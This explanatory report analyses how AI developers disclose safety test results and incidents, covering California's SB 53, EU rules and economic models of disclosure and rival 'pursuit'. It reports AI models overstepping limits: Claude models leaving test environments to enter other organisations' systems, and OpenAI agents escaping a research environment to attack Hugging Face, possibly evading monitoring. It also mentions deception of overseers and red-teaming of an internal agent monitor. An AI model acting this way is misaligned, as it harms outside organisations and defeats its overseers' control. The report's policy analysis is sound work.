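# Voluntary disclosure of safety test results by AI developers, and how competitors respond

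## What AI developers publish about safety tests, and what is still voluntary

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and publish some of the results. Some also publish accounts of tests that went wrong. Disclosure was voluntary at first. California and the European Union now require some of it, and New York will soon, but developers still decide how much detail to give, and often whether to tell the public anything about models they never release. Competitors who read these reports may check their own systems for the same faults or start publishing similar reports. They may also relax their own safety rules or rush their next model, so the effect of disclosure on public safety depends partly on how competitors respond.

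### Tests and the documents that report them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A dangerous-capability test shows whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people without expert training, and also checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes both tests in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

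In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

Developers report most of their results in a system card (or model card), a document released with a model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns such documents into trading cards. The OpenAI card's results on general ability include a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning that rates a model's efficiency relative to people. Findings about danger are more often judgements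 against a threshold. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The thresholds come from a safety framework, a developer's written rules on which test results require which safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them even during development. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

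Unlike a report of test results, an incident report describes an event that nobody planned. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A near miss is an unplanned event that could have done serious harm but did not.

### Promises to publish, 2023 to 2026

The first broad promise came in 2023, when the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies; Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering their safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applied only to models more powerful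 overall than the company's current best, and it covered dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that these were "responsible to publicly disclose". The text names no outside judge of what is responsible, so in practice the company decides. The signatories also agreed to join a forum for sharing information about emerging dangers and attempts to get round safeguards, but they did not promise to publish incidents.

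At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR counts four more that have joined since. With a company's framework and system card, readers can compare its test results with its own thresholds and ask whether it did what it said it would.

The most recent promise moves away from publication. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. None of the layers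 requires publishing what the auditors find. The signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026), but the public would have to base that confidence largely on knowing that the audits exist.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Under it, the companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino points out that this language followed a series of incident disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Those disclosures may have shaped what all six companies promised, although the sequence of events does not establish it.

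The federal government's scheme for reviewing frontier models is also closed to outsiders. It rests on an executive order of 2 June 2026 and a voluntary framework that the White House had still not released in September. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for the text in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

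### What the law requires as of December 2026

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

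A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish this information in a system card.

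Because the Act requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, a company that breaks its own rules can now be breaking state law, even though it still writes most of those rules itself. Within weeks, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the Act with its GPT-5.3 Codex model, and the company rejected the claim, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that February. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that discloses more than the law requires therefore takes on some legal risk for the extra statements.

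Developers still decide much of what they publish. The Act requires only summaries, so they can withhold raw scores, test questions and the number of attempts a model had. It covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework, which excludes exploratory tests and tests that broke down before producing a result. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

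Unreleased models are a larger gap. The duty to publish results begins only when a developer makes a model available to third parties for purposes other than evaluation. A company that shelves a model because of its test results does not have to publish them. For models used inside the company, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but these summaries are confidential. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. Some developers publish such information anyway. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test scores and reported a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems.

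The rules on incidents are narrower still. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four situations:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
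- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most near misses fall outside this list, and the best-known incident of 2026 may too. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars meets none of the first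 three descriptions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the agents did to evade OpenAI's monitoring and on what "materially increased" means. The state sued OpenAI in November, and the title page of its complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Even the incident reports that the law requires will not reach competitors in a usable form. California exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is to issue an annual summary from 1 January 2027, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated. A developer will therefore almost always learn the details of a named competitor's incident only if someone chooses to disclose them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, lists ensuring that the government itself receives enough information on serious incidents among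 California's unfinished tasks.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The governor signed it in December 2025, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

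The European Union relies more on reports to the regulator. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and red-team them, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties, but the Act binds them either way. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must give the AI Office a report on each model that covers, among other things, how they use it to develop other models. The Code calls for public summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European officials may know a good deal about a model that its maker's competitors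 do not.

### What would count as a peer response

A peer response is a change in a competitor's conduct that follows a disclosure and plausibly results from it. Charnock and colleagues expect publication to have two opposing effects. A company may improve its safeguards because it wants to be seen as "best in class" after a rival publicly demonstrates better ones. But if a rival reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, the company may feel compelled to accelerate its own. Pursuit, meaning a decision to speed up after a rival's disclosure, is the response that safety advocates have most reason to fear. The researchers infer both effects from companies' incentives and do not measure either.

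If a disclosure prompted a competitor to change what it does, the change must come after the disclosure, and soon enough for the disclosure to explain it. Timing is weak evidence, though, because developers publish so often that almost anything one of them does will come within weeks of some rival's report. The Free Systems index contains 28 model cards from nine developers, dated between April 2025 and September 2026, including five from the final month.

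The evidence that a disclosure influenced a competitor is stronger if the competitor cites it as a reason for its response. SB 53 should make such statements easier to find, since a large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish a justification. Stated reasons still call for some caution, because a company that weakens a safeguard looks better if it can cite a rival's actions, and one that copies a good practice may prefer to present it as its own idea.

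To count as a response to a rival's disclosure, a company's conduct should also differ from what it had already planned. If the company had announced an audit or set a release date before its rival published, the disclosure did not cause either. Dated versions of safety frameworks provide a baseline for identifying changes in the rules. Release schedules are mostly secret, so pursuit is harder to establish than copying. Private checks are even harder to detect. A developer that reads about a rival's incident and searches its own records has responded even if it finds nothing, but it may never mention the search.

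Finally, nothing else should explain why both companies acted. A developer that published its first safety framework in late 2024 may have been imitating Anthropic or OpenAI, but if it had signed the Seoul commitments, it had also promised to publish one. Since January 2026, the law has also given developers a shared reason to disclose. If two large developers start including similar summaries of catastrophic risk in their system cards, both may simply be complying with SB 53.

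## Why a developer publishes bad results or keeps them back

Developers decide whether to publish the results of many safety tests, and competitors can respond only to the results they learn about. A bad result is one that makes a model look less safe, such as a finding that it can help a novice develop a weapon or that its safeguards fail under attack. Publishing such a result seems to hurt the developer, yet developers sometimes do it when no law requires it. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that sell products or shares, and their models show when self-interest alone is enough to make a company disclose bad news.

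### Unravelling

Suppose many developers have each tested a model for safety, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Customers pay more for safer models. For simplicity, assume each developer earns an amount equal to the score customers believe its model has. Customers can check any result a developer publishes, but they have to guess the score if it publishes nothing.

If every developer stayed silent, customers would value each model at the average, 50. Any developer with a result above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they have published, only results between 0 and 50 remain hidden, so customers value a silent developer's model at 25. Developers with results between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which lowers that value to 12.5. This repeats until all but the very worst have published and customers treat silence as a score of 0. Economists call this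 unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981.

On this account, a developer with a score of 10 publishes it because customers would otherwise assume a worse score, so a law requiring disclosure would add nothing.

The unravelling argument assumes that customers can verify results, but outsiders can verify few of the claims that AI developers make. Charnock and colleagues point out that a report about a company's internal models is hard to confirm without access to them, so a developer could understate the risks. They think developers have little incentive to do this, because published claims form a record that regulators can later hold against them. Unravelling starts when developers publish good results, which makes everyone else's silence look suspicious. But if customers discount good results, even honest ones, because they cannot check them, the best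 developers gain little by publishing, and a developer with a bad result can stay silent without arousing suspicion.

Outside checks can restore some of that credibility. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) suggests that a company could publish its test results and have a reputable independent body attest to them. Something similar has begun in frontier AI. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and released a joint assessment of their risks.

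Customers also need to know what a result means. In the example, everyone uses the same 100-point scale, but AI developers set their own thresholds and choose many of their own tests. A reader cannot easily tell whether one company's "High" rating is worse than another's finding that its model is "on the cusp" of something.

Developers can also mislead readers by choosing which test results to publish. If a developer runs five unrelated tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best result, the published score will average 83. Readers who do not know about the other four tests will take an ordinary model for a very safe one, much as doctors could overrate a drug when its maker left unfavourable trials unpublished. Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues (2022) model two competing firms whose products differ in two qualities. The firms reveal everything if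 disclosure is free. If disclosure costs something, each firm withholds some information, and what it withholds depends partly on which quality is its relative strength.

### The cost of publishing

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that when disclosure has a cost, the unravelling stops before everyone discloses. Suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing any result. A developer that scored 15 would be left with only 5, so it may prefer to stay silent and be thought mediocre.

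To find where publication stops, call the cut-off t. Developers with results below t stay silent. Their results range evenly from 0 to t, so customers value silence at t/2. A developer whose result is exactly t earns t − 10 if it publishes and t/2 if it does not. At the cut-off the two must be equal:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Developers keep back results below 20, and customers value every developer that doesn't publish at 10. A developer with a score of 25 still publishes, because it is left with 15 after the publishing cost of 10, which is better than the 10 it would get by not publishing. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 no developer would publish.

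The clerical part of this cost is probably small for AI developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lists independent validation, redaction of details that attackers could use, and coordination with others as costs of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues expect the main expense of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company must inventory them. Later reports should be fairly cheap for a company that already produces system cards.

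The larger drawbacks of publishing come from what readers can do with the information. Charnock and colleagues note that competitors could learn from a report on internal models about a new training run well before release, or how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. They could also discover uses for the models that they had not thought of. Rivals can even learn from a published warning that they have fallen behind.

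Attackers also read what developers publish, and the risk this creates depends on the subject. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods of training a model to behave well, which a company can usually describe without exposing a weakness, from safeguards such as monitors and classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests or conduct), whose details could help someone evade them. One would therefore expect developers to write freely about training and sparingly about monitoring even if both work well, so thin reporting on safeguards is weak evidence of a bad result. The researchers propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to auditors or regulators, which reduces the risk but leaves the public with less to check.

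Companies also fear for their reputations, but this fear differs from the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, which applies to good and bad results alike. The reputational harm comes from the weak result itself, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping quiet if customers correctly inferred a weak result from silence. Reputation explains secrecy only where customers fail to make that inference, or have good reason not to.

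More competition does not necessarily lead firms to disclose more. In a model where products suit different tastes and disclosure is costly, Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that a cartel would be expected to disclose more than two competing firms. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises a related worry, that a developer may not want to expose itself to business risks unless it is sure that its competitors will do the same. It suggests that developers make a joint commitment and each pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages for taking part in good faith.

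### Results that may not exist

Customers also have less reason to infer a bad result from silence if the developer may have no result to report. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose publishing is again free, but customers think there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test.

Imagine 200 developers, of whom 100 have not tested their models. The true scores of those models average 50, though nobody knows them individually. The other 100 have results spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with results below a cut-off t stay silent. There are t such developers, and their results average t/2. Customers cannot tell them from the 100 that did not test, so they value every silent developer at the average of the combined group:

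(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

A developer exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives 5,000 + t²/2 = 100t + t², which simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000. Adding 10,000 to both sides gives (t + 100)² = 20,000, so t is about 41.

A developer with a result of 30 therefore stays silent and is treated as if it had scored 41. A developer with a result of 45 publishes it, even though it is below average, because silence would also get it treated as a 41. Untested developers are treated as a 41 too, although their models are worth 50 on average. They would like to prove that they have no results to withhold, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a private auditor could certify that a company does not know something.

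How much developers hide depends on how sure customers are that a test took place. If the chance that no test was run is q, the cut-off is 100 × √q / (1 + √q). This gives 41 when q is one half, 24 when it is one in ten, and 9 when it is one in a hundred. A rule that only required companies to say which tests they had run would therefore lead them to publish some bad results they would otherwise withhold. Safety frameworks partly have the same effect, since a reader who knows that a company has promised a test can ask about the result.

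Outsiders often do not know that an unreleased model exists or that a developer ran an exploratory test, so a missing result attracts no suspicion. The same reasoning suggests that developers will disclose an incident more readily if it affected someone outside the company. If a model enters another organisation's systems, that organisation may find out and report it first, but nobody outside the company sees a near miss in a sealed test environment.

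Developers can face both obstacles at once. With a publishing cost of 10 and a 50% chance that no test was run, the cut-off rises to about 52, so more than half of all results stay hidden. These numbers depend on the assumption that results are evenly spread, and they don't measure the actual share of AI tests that go unpublished. To measure that share, Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential evaluation logs, which developers would have to file with an oversight body or an outside evaluator.

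### Customers and courts

So far, all customers have drawn the right conclusion from silence. If some do not, developers still hide some results even when publishing is free and everyone knows that the tests took place, as Dearden and colleagues also find. Suppose that half the customers reason correctly and value a silent developer at t/2, while the rest treat it as average and value it at 50. A silent developer then earns half of t/2 plus half of 50, or t/4 + 25. A developer at the cut-off would earn t by publishing. Setting the two amounts equal gives a cut-off of about 33, and developers that score below it stay silent.

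Some customers may never have thought about the danger. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist that sells both to people who know the product might have adverse effects and to people who do not. The firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of customers is unaware, because it does not want to alert them. A developer that reports a new kind of failure, such as a model deceiving its overseers, may be in this position. Customers learn from its report that such failures happen, and a competitor that has not looked for them seems safer by comparison.

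A deeper reason to doubt that customers will punish silence about AI risks is that the harm may fall on someone else. In the economists' examples, the buyer usually suffers the harm, but a company that buys a coding assistant is unlikely to be the victim if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. The company may care far more about price and reliability, and pay no less for a model whose developer doesn't disclose its biological risks. Members of the public have the most at stake, but they were not going to buy the model, so they cannot penalise its developer by refusing to. Governments, investors and prospective employees may do so on the public's behalf, though they have interests of their own.

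Legal risk can discourage a developer from publishing bad results or from withholding them. Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosing safety information may expose a developer to liability, and they propose "safe harbors", which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk adds to that exposure. But companies have also faced possible liability for not disclosing risks, as in the litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco that Polinsky and Shavell mention.

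The threat of punishment for hiding bad news also changes what investors infer from silence. In *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), firms that risk being sued for withholding bad news publish less good news, because investors who expect a firm to reveal bad news are already reassured by its silence. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that a stricter legal environment can be an efficient way to get information out, particularly if the information is commercially sensitive. This would be a reasonable trade for AI safety, since withholding a warning can do more harm than withholding good news, but it depends on courts being able to find out what the company knew.

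### Disclosure duties and the incentive to test

A company can avoid disclosing a bad result by never obtaining it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model of this possibility, companies decide whether to pay for a test that reveals how much harm their product does. The rules then either require them to publish the result or let them withhold it. A test is always worth more to the company if disclosure is voluntary, because the company can use a good result and withhold a bad one.

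One of their examples shows how much this can matter. A product costs nothing to make and causes harm of 4 with probability one quarter and 6 with probability three quarters, so the expected harm is 5.5. Nine in ten consumers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. Testing it costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the others.

Suppose the law requires disclosure. A company that has not tested can sell only to consumers who value the product at 7. It charges them 1.5, the value less the expected harm, and earns 0.15 per potential customer. If it tests and finds a harm of 4, it can charge 1 and sell to everyone, earning 1. If it finds a harm of 6, it must disclose that and earns only 0.1. Before paying for the test, a company that tests earns 0.325 on average, 0.175 more than one that does not. The cheapest test costs 0.2, so no company tests.

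If disclosure is voluntary, a company that finds a harm of 6 doesn't publish the result. Consumers know that some silent companies are hiding bad results, so they put the expected harm of a silent company's product at 5.71. A silent company earns 0.129 whether or not it has tested. A company that tests now earns 0.346 on average before the cost of the test, about 0.218 more than one that doesn't, so companies with cheap tests run them. In this example, half of the extra value of testing comes from no longer having to publish bad news, and half comes from the suspicion that now falls on untested companies. Total welfare rises from 0.15 to 0.163 because consumers learn about some safe products that nobody would otherwise have tested.

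The result reverses if companies would test anyway. Polinsky and Shavell change the probability of the lower harm to 80%. A test is then worth 0.22 even under a duty to disclose, so the same companies test under both rules. Welfare is higher with the duty, at 0.79 against 0.70, because consumers no longer buy products whose harm exceeds their value. Whether a duty helps depends on how many tests it discourages and how much damage hiding the results would do.

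In the example that favours voluntary disclosure, concealment does limited damage. Even when a company conceals a harm of 6, only people who value the product at 7 buy it, so each sale still creates more value than harm. A concealed danger in an AI model could injure thousands of people who gained nothing from the model. Such losses would strengthen the case for a duty to disclose, although the duty would still be useless if it did not lead anyone to look for the danger.

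The model also assumes that each company makes a different product, so consumers learn nothing about one company's product from another's results. Frontier models are more alike than that, and medical devices offer some evidence of what happens when results do carry over. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for certain devices and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had previously withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to information about competitors' products, and less because they could no longer keep their own bad news private. The study measured innovation, so it does not show that firms tested less, but it does suggest that a disclosure rule can affect a company most through what it reveals about others.

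Liability can also make companies care about risks. If a company must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was, customers no longer need to know the risk when they decide whether to buy. Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure then have the same effect. If customers can also take precautions, the company has a reason to publish unfavourable results, because it will owe careful customers less compensation. This works only if the company actually pays for the harm. Friehe and Schulte show in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability* that a firm may have too little incentive to learn about a risk when it is not fully liable for the harm. An AI developer could be in that position if a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth.

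In a 2026 paper, *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information*, Tim Friehe and Elisabeth Schulte compared the two kinds of disclosure, considering observability, liability and the correlation between products' risks. Ding cites the paper when cautioning that if published results change after a government makes disclosure compulsory, part of the change may come from companies running different tests.

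It may also matter whether outsiders can see that a company is investigating. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) considers a firm that can look for evidence about its supplier's social and environmental effects. If the firm does not already know those effects, the market learns most when the investigation is hidden and disclosure is voluntary. This is in tension with Dye's model, in which companies disclose more results when outsiders know that a test took place. If a rule reveals which companies have tested, those that have not are no longer suspected of hiding something, so they have one less reason to test.

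AI governance researchers have raised the same concern but have not measured it. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, although they also expect mandatory reporting to discourage developers from sacrificing safety for speed. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, see a similar risk that pressure to publish will make companies reluctant to examine their internal governance too closely. Developers still need test results to design safeguards and fix faults, so the deterrent is probably strongest for tests that do little for the product, such as a search for signs that a model would sabotage its developer's research.

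A government can reduce the problem by requiring the tests as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the state could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can. American rules, for instance, require makers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Under the European Union's testing duties, a provider of the most capable AI models cannot lawfully avoid bad results by not testing. California's duty to publish covers only what is in the developer's own framework, so a developer worried about a test's results has a reason to leave that test out.

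Even a required test can be weak. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company either tests or does not, and if it tests, it learns the exact risk. But a dangerous-capability test can miss an ability that an AI model has, especially if the testers allow the model few attempts or little time. A developer that must publish whatever it finds could run every required test and deliberately limit how much it learns.

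## When a safety warning shows rivals that they are behind

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous is often also evidence that its developer is ahead, so a competitor that reads a safety warning may learn that it has fallen behind. To break into well-defended software, a model has to read large programs, find rare mistakes and plan an attack in many steps, and customers pay for the same skills in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its Claude Mythos Preview model, attributed the model's hacking ability to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

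Some safety findings are weaker evidence of a model's ability. If testers get past a model's safeguards, for instance, the result may reveal more about the safeguards than about what the model can do.

### Ding's model

In November 2026 Ding, of Renmin University of China, modelled this double message as a game between two AI laboratories, a developer and its rival. The developer has just tested an AI model. It knows whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability, whether its own research is at an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to publish a warning. The rival knows none of this. The developer can stay silent even if it has evidence, but it cannot publish a warning without evidence.

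The warning proves that the danger exists but contains no other test scores. Defenders, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software, use it to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both the developer and its rival. The rival then decides whether to keep its schedule or speed up, for instance by starting a training run earlier.

The rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is that the developer is advanced. In Ding's numerical example, accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the developer is advanced, because the rival can still win part of the market, and nothing otherwise. Accelerating costs 3. A proven danger adds another 3, since rushing is then more likely to cause an accident. If the rival reads a warning and puts the chance that the developer is advanced at m, it expects to gain this much by accelerating:

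10m − 3 − 3

The gain is positive only if m is above 60%, which is the threshold for pursuit.

In the example, one test in five finds a danger. The developer is advanced in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Without any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule. If it saw a dangerous result picked at random, it would put m, the chance that the developer is advanced, at 70% and accelerate.

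But developers choose whether to publish, and an advanced one has a bigger lead to lose. An advanced developer loses 3 if its rival accelerates, and a less advanced one loses 1. Suppose either kind gains 4 from publishing a warning, before subtracting a publishing cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates with probability x after a warning, an advanced developer publishes when its publishing cost is below 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one when its publishing cost is below 4 − x.

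If the rival ignored every warning, both kinds of developer would publish equally often. A warning would then still imply a 70% chance that the developer was advanced, and accelerating would pay. If the rival always accelerated, so many advanced developers would stay silent that the chance would drop to about 44%, and accelerating would lose money. In equilibrium the rival accelerates just often enough to keep m at 60%, where it gains nothing either way:

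0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6

This gives x = 20/33, so a warning triggers pursuit with probability 60.61%. Among developers with evidence of a danger, 18.18% of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28.28% of the others. Given the same evidence, a developer with a publishing cost of 3 would warn the public if it were less advanced and stay silent if it were advanced.

### Rewards for warnings

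The return of 4 has two parts. Defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points. The developer would lose 25 in an accident, so this reduction is worth 0.75 to it. The other 3.25 is an outside reward, which could be a subsidy, good publicity or legal protection of the kind that Kolt and colleagues propose.

A developer that gets no outside reward will warn only if the warning makes an accident less likely. In the example, pursuit after a proven danger raises the chance of an accident by 4 points, so a warning makes an accident more likely overall if it triggers pursuit more than 75% of the time. An unrewarded developer would not publish such a warning, since it would also have to pay the publishing cost and risk its lead. The rival faces the same accident, so a warning that lowers the risk for the developer lowers it for the rival too.

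A developer that gets an outside reward may publish a warning even if it makes an accident more likely. The table gives the results at four levels of return. Changes in risk are relative to a world without warnings.

| Return from reporting | Advanced developers that warn | Others that warn | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.41% | 5.30% | 11.36% | −0.0202 |
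| 2.475 | 11.25% | 17.50% | 37.50% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.0767 |

A modest reward helps because developers do not consider the harm an accident would do to others, so without a reward they warn too rarely. Beyond a return of 2.475, extra pursuit by rivals reduces safety more than extra warnings improve it. Above 4.95, the public would be safer with no warnings.

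Doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers pursuit, so total pursuit quadruples. This holds up to a return of 6.6, where pursuit becomes certain. Throughout that range, 60% of the developers that issue warnings are advanced. Someone who checked only the number and quality of published warnings would conclude that the reward was working and miss the extra pursuit.

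By the same arithmetic, requiring developers to publish every dangerous result would raise accident risk by 0.2 points in this example. The rival would put the chance that each result came from an advanced project at 70%, and would always accelerate.

Another weakness of unrewarded warnings is that developers may never issue them. At a return of 0.75, there is a second equilibrium in which every developer stays silent because the rival would treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. The rival would then be certain to pursue, which would lower even a less advanced developer's payoff by 1, more than it gains by reporting. Ding argues that this silence is unstable because less advanced developers have the most to gain from issuing a warning, and a rational rival would realise that.

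Ding adds a confidential channel to the example in which a public warning brings a return of 4, so that developers can warn defenders without alerting the rival. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points and brings a return of 3.75. An advanced developer that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 to avoid a possible loss of 3 from pursuit. It is indifferent between the two channels when the chance of pursuit after a public warning is 0.25/3, or 8.33%. If pursuit were any more likely, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to public warnings. The chance of pursuit after a public warning therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%.

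About a third of the advanced developers that report now do so confidentially, and the rest still report publicly. More developers of both kinds report, and accident risk falls by 0.1593 points instead of 0.0244. With only the confidential channel, the formulas give a fall of 0.125 points, so in this example the public is safest when developers have both channels.

### Several rivals and slow defenders

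Ding's numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much an AI developer gains by catching up, or how much a warning reduces the risk of an accident. Even in the example, the effects are small. The chance of an accident is 3.6% without any warnings, and the confidential channel lowers it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The model has one rival, but a real warning reaches several. If five rivals each had an independent 8.33% chance of accelerating, the chance that at least one did so would be about 35%. A developer that foresaw this would publish less often. Each rival might also gain less from catching up if the others were also trying to, so the total effect on pursuit is hard to predict. When Ding allows for uncertainty about how much acceleration would cost the rival, the main results hold, but the share of warnings that come from advanced developers rises slightly with the reward.

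The model also treats the benefit from defence as fixed, but in practice it depends on how fast defenders can work. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Once defenders have such a backlog, another warning of the same kind helps them less. Ding also treats the benefit from defence and the harm from pursuit as separate amounts, but pursuit can reduce the benefit by shortening the time defenders have before others gain the same ability. However, a rival that catches up may offer defenders a second good tool.

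### Knowing where rivals stand

Older models of technology races examine what happens when competitors know one another's capabilities, whether or not anyone chose to reveal them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

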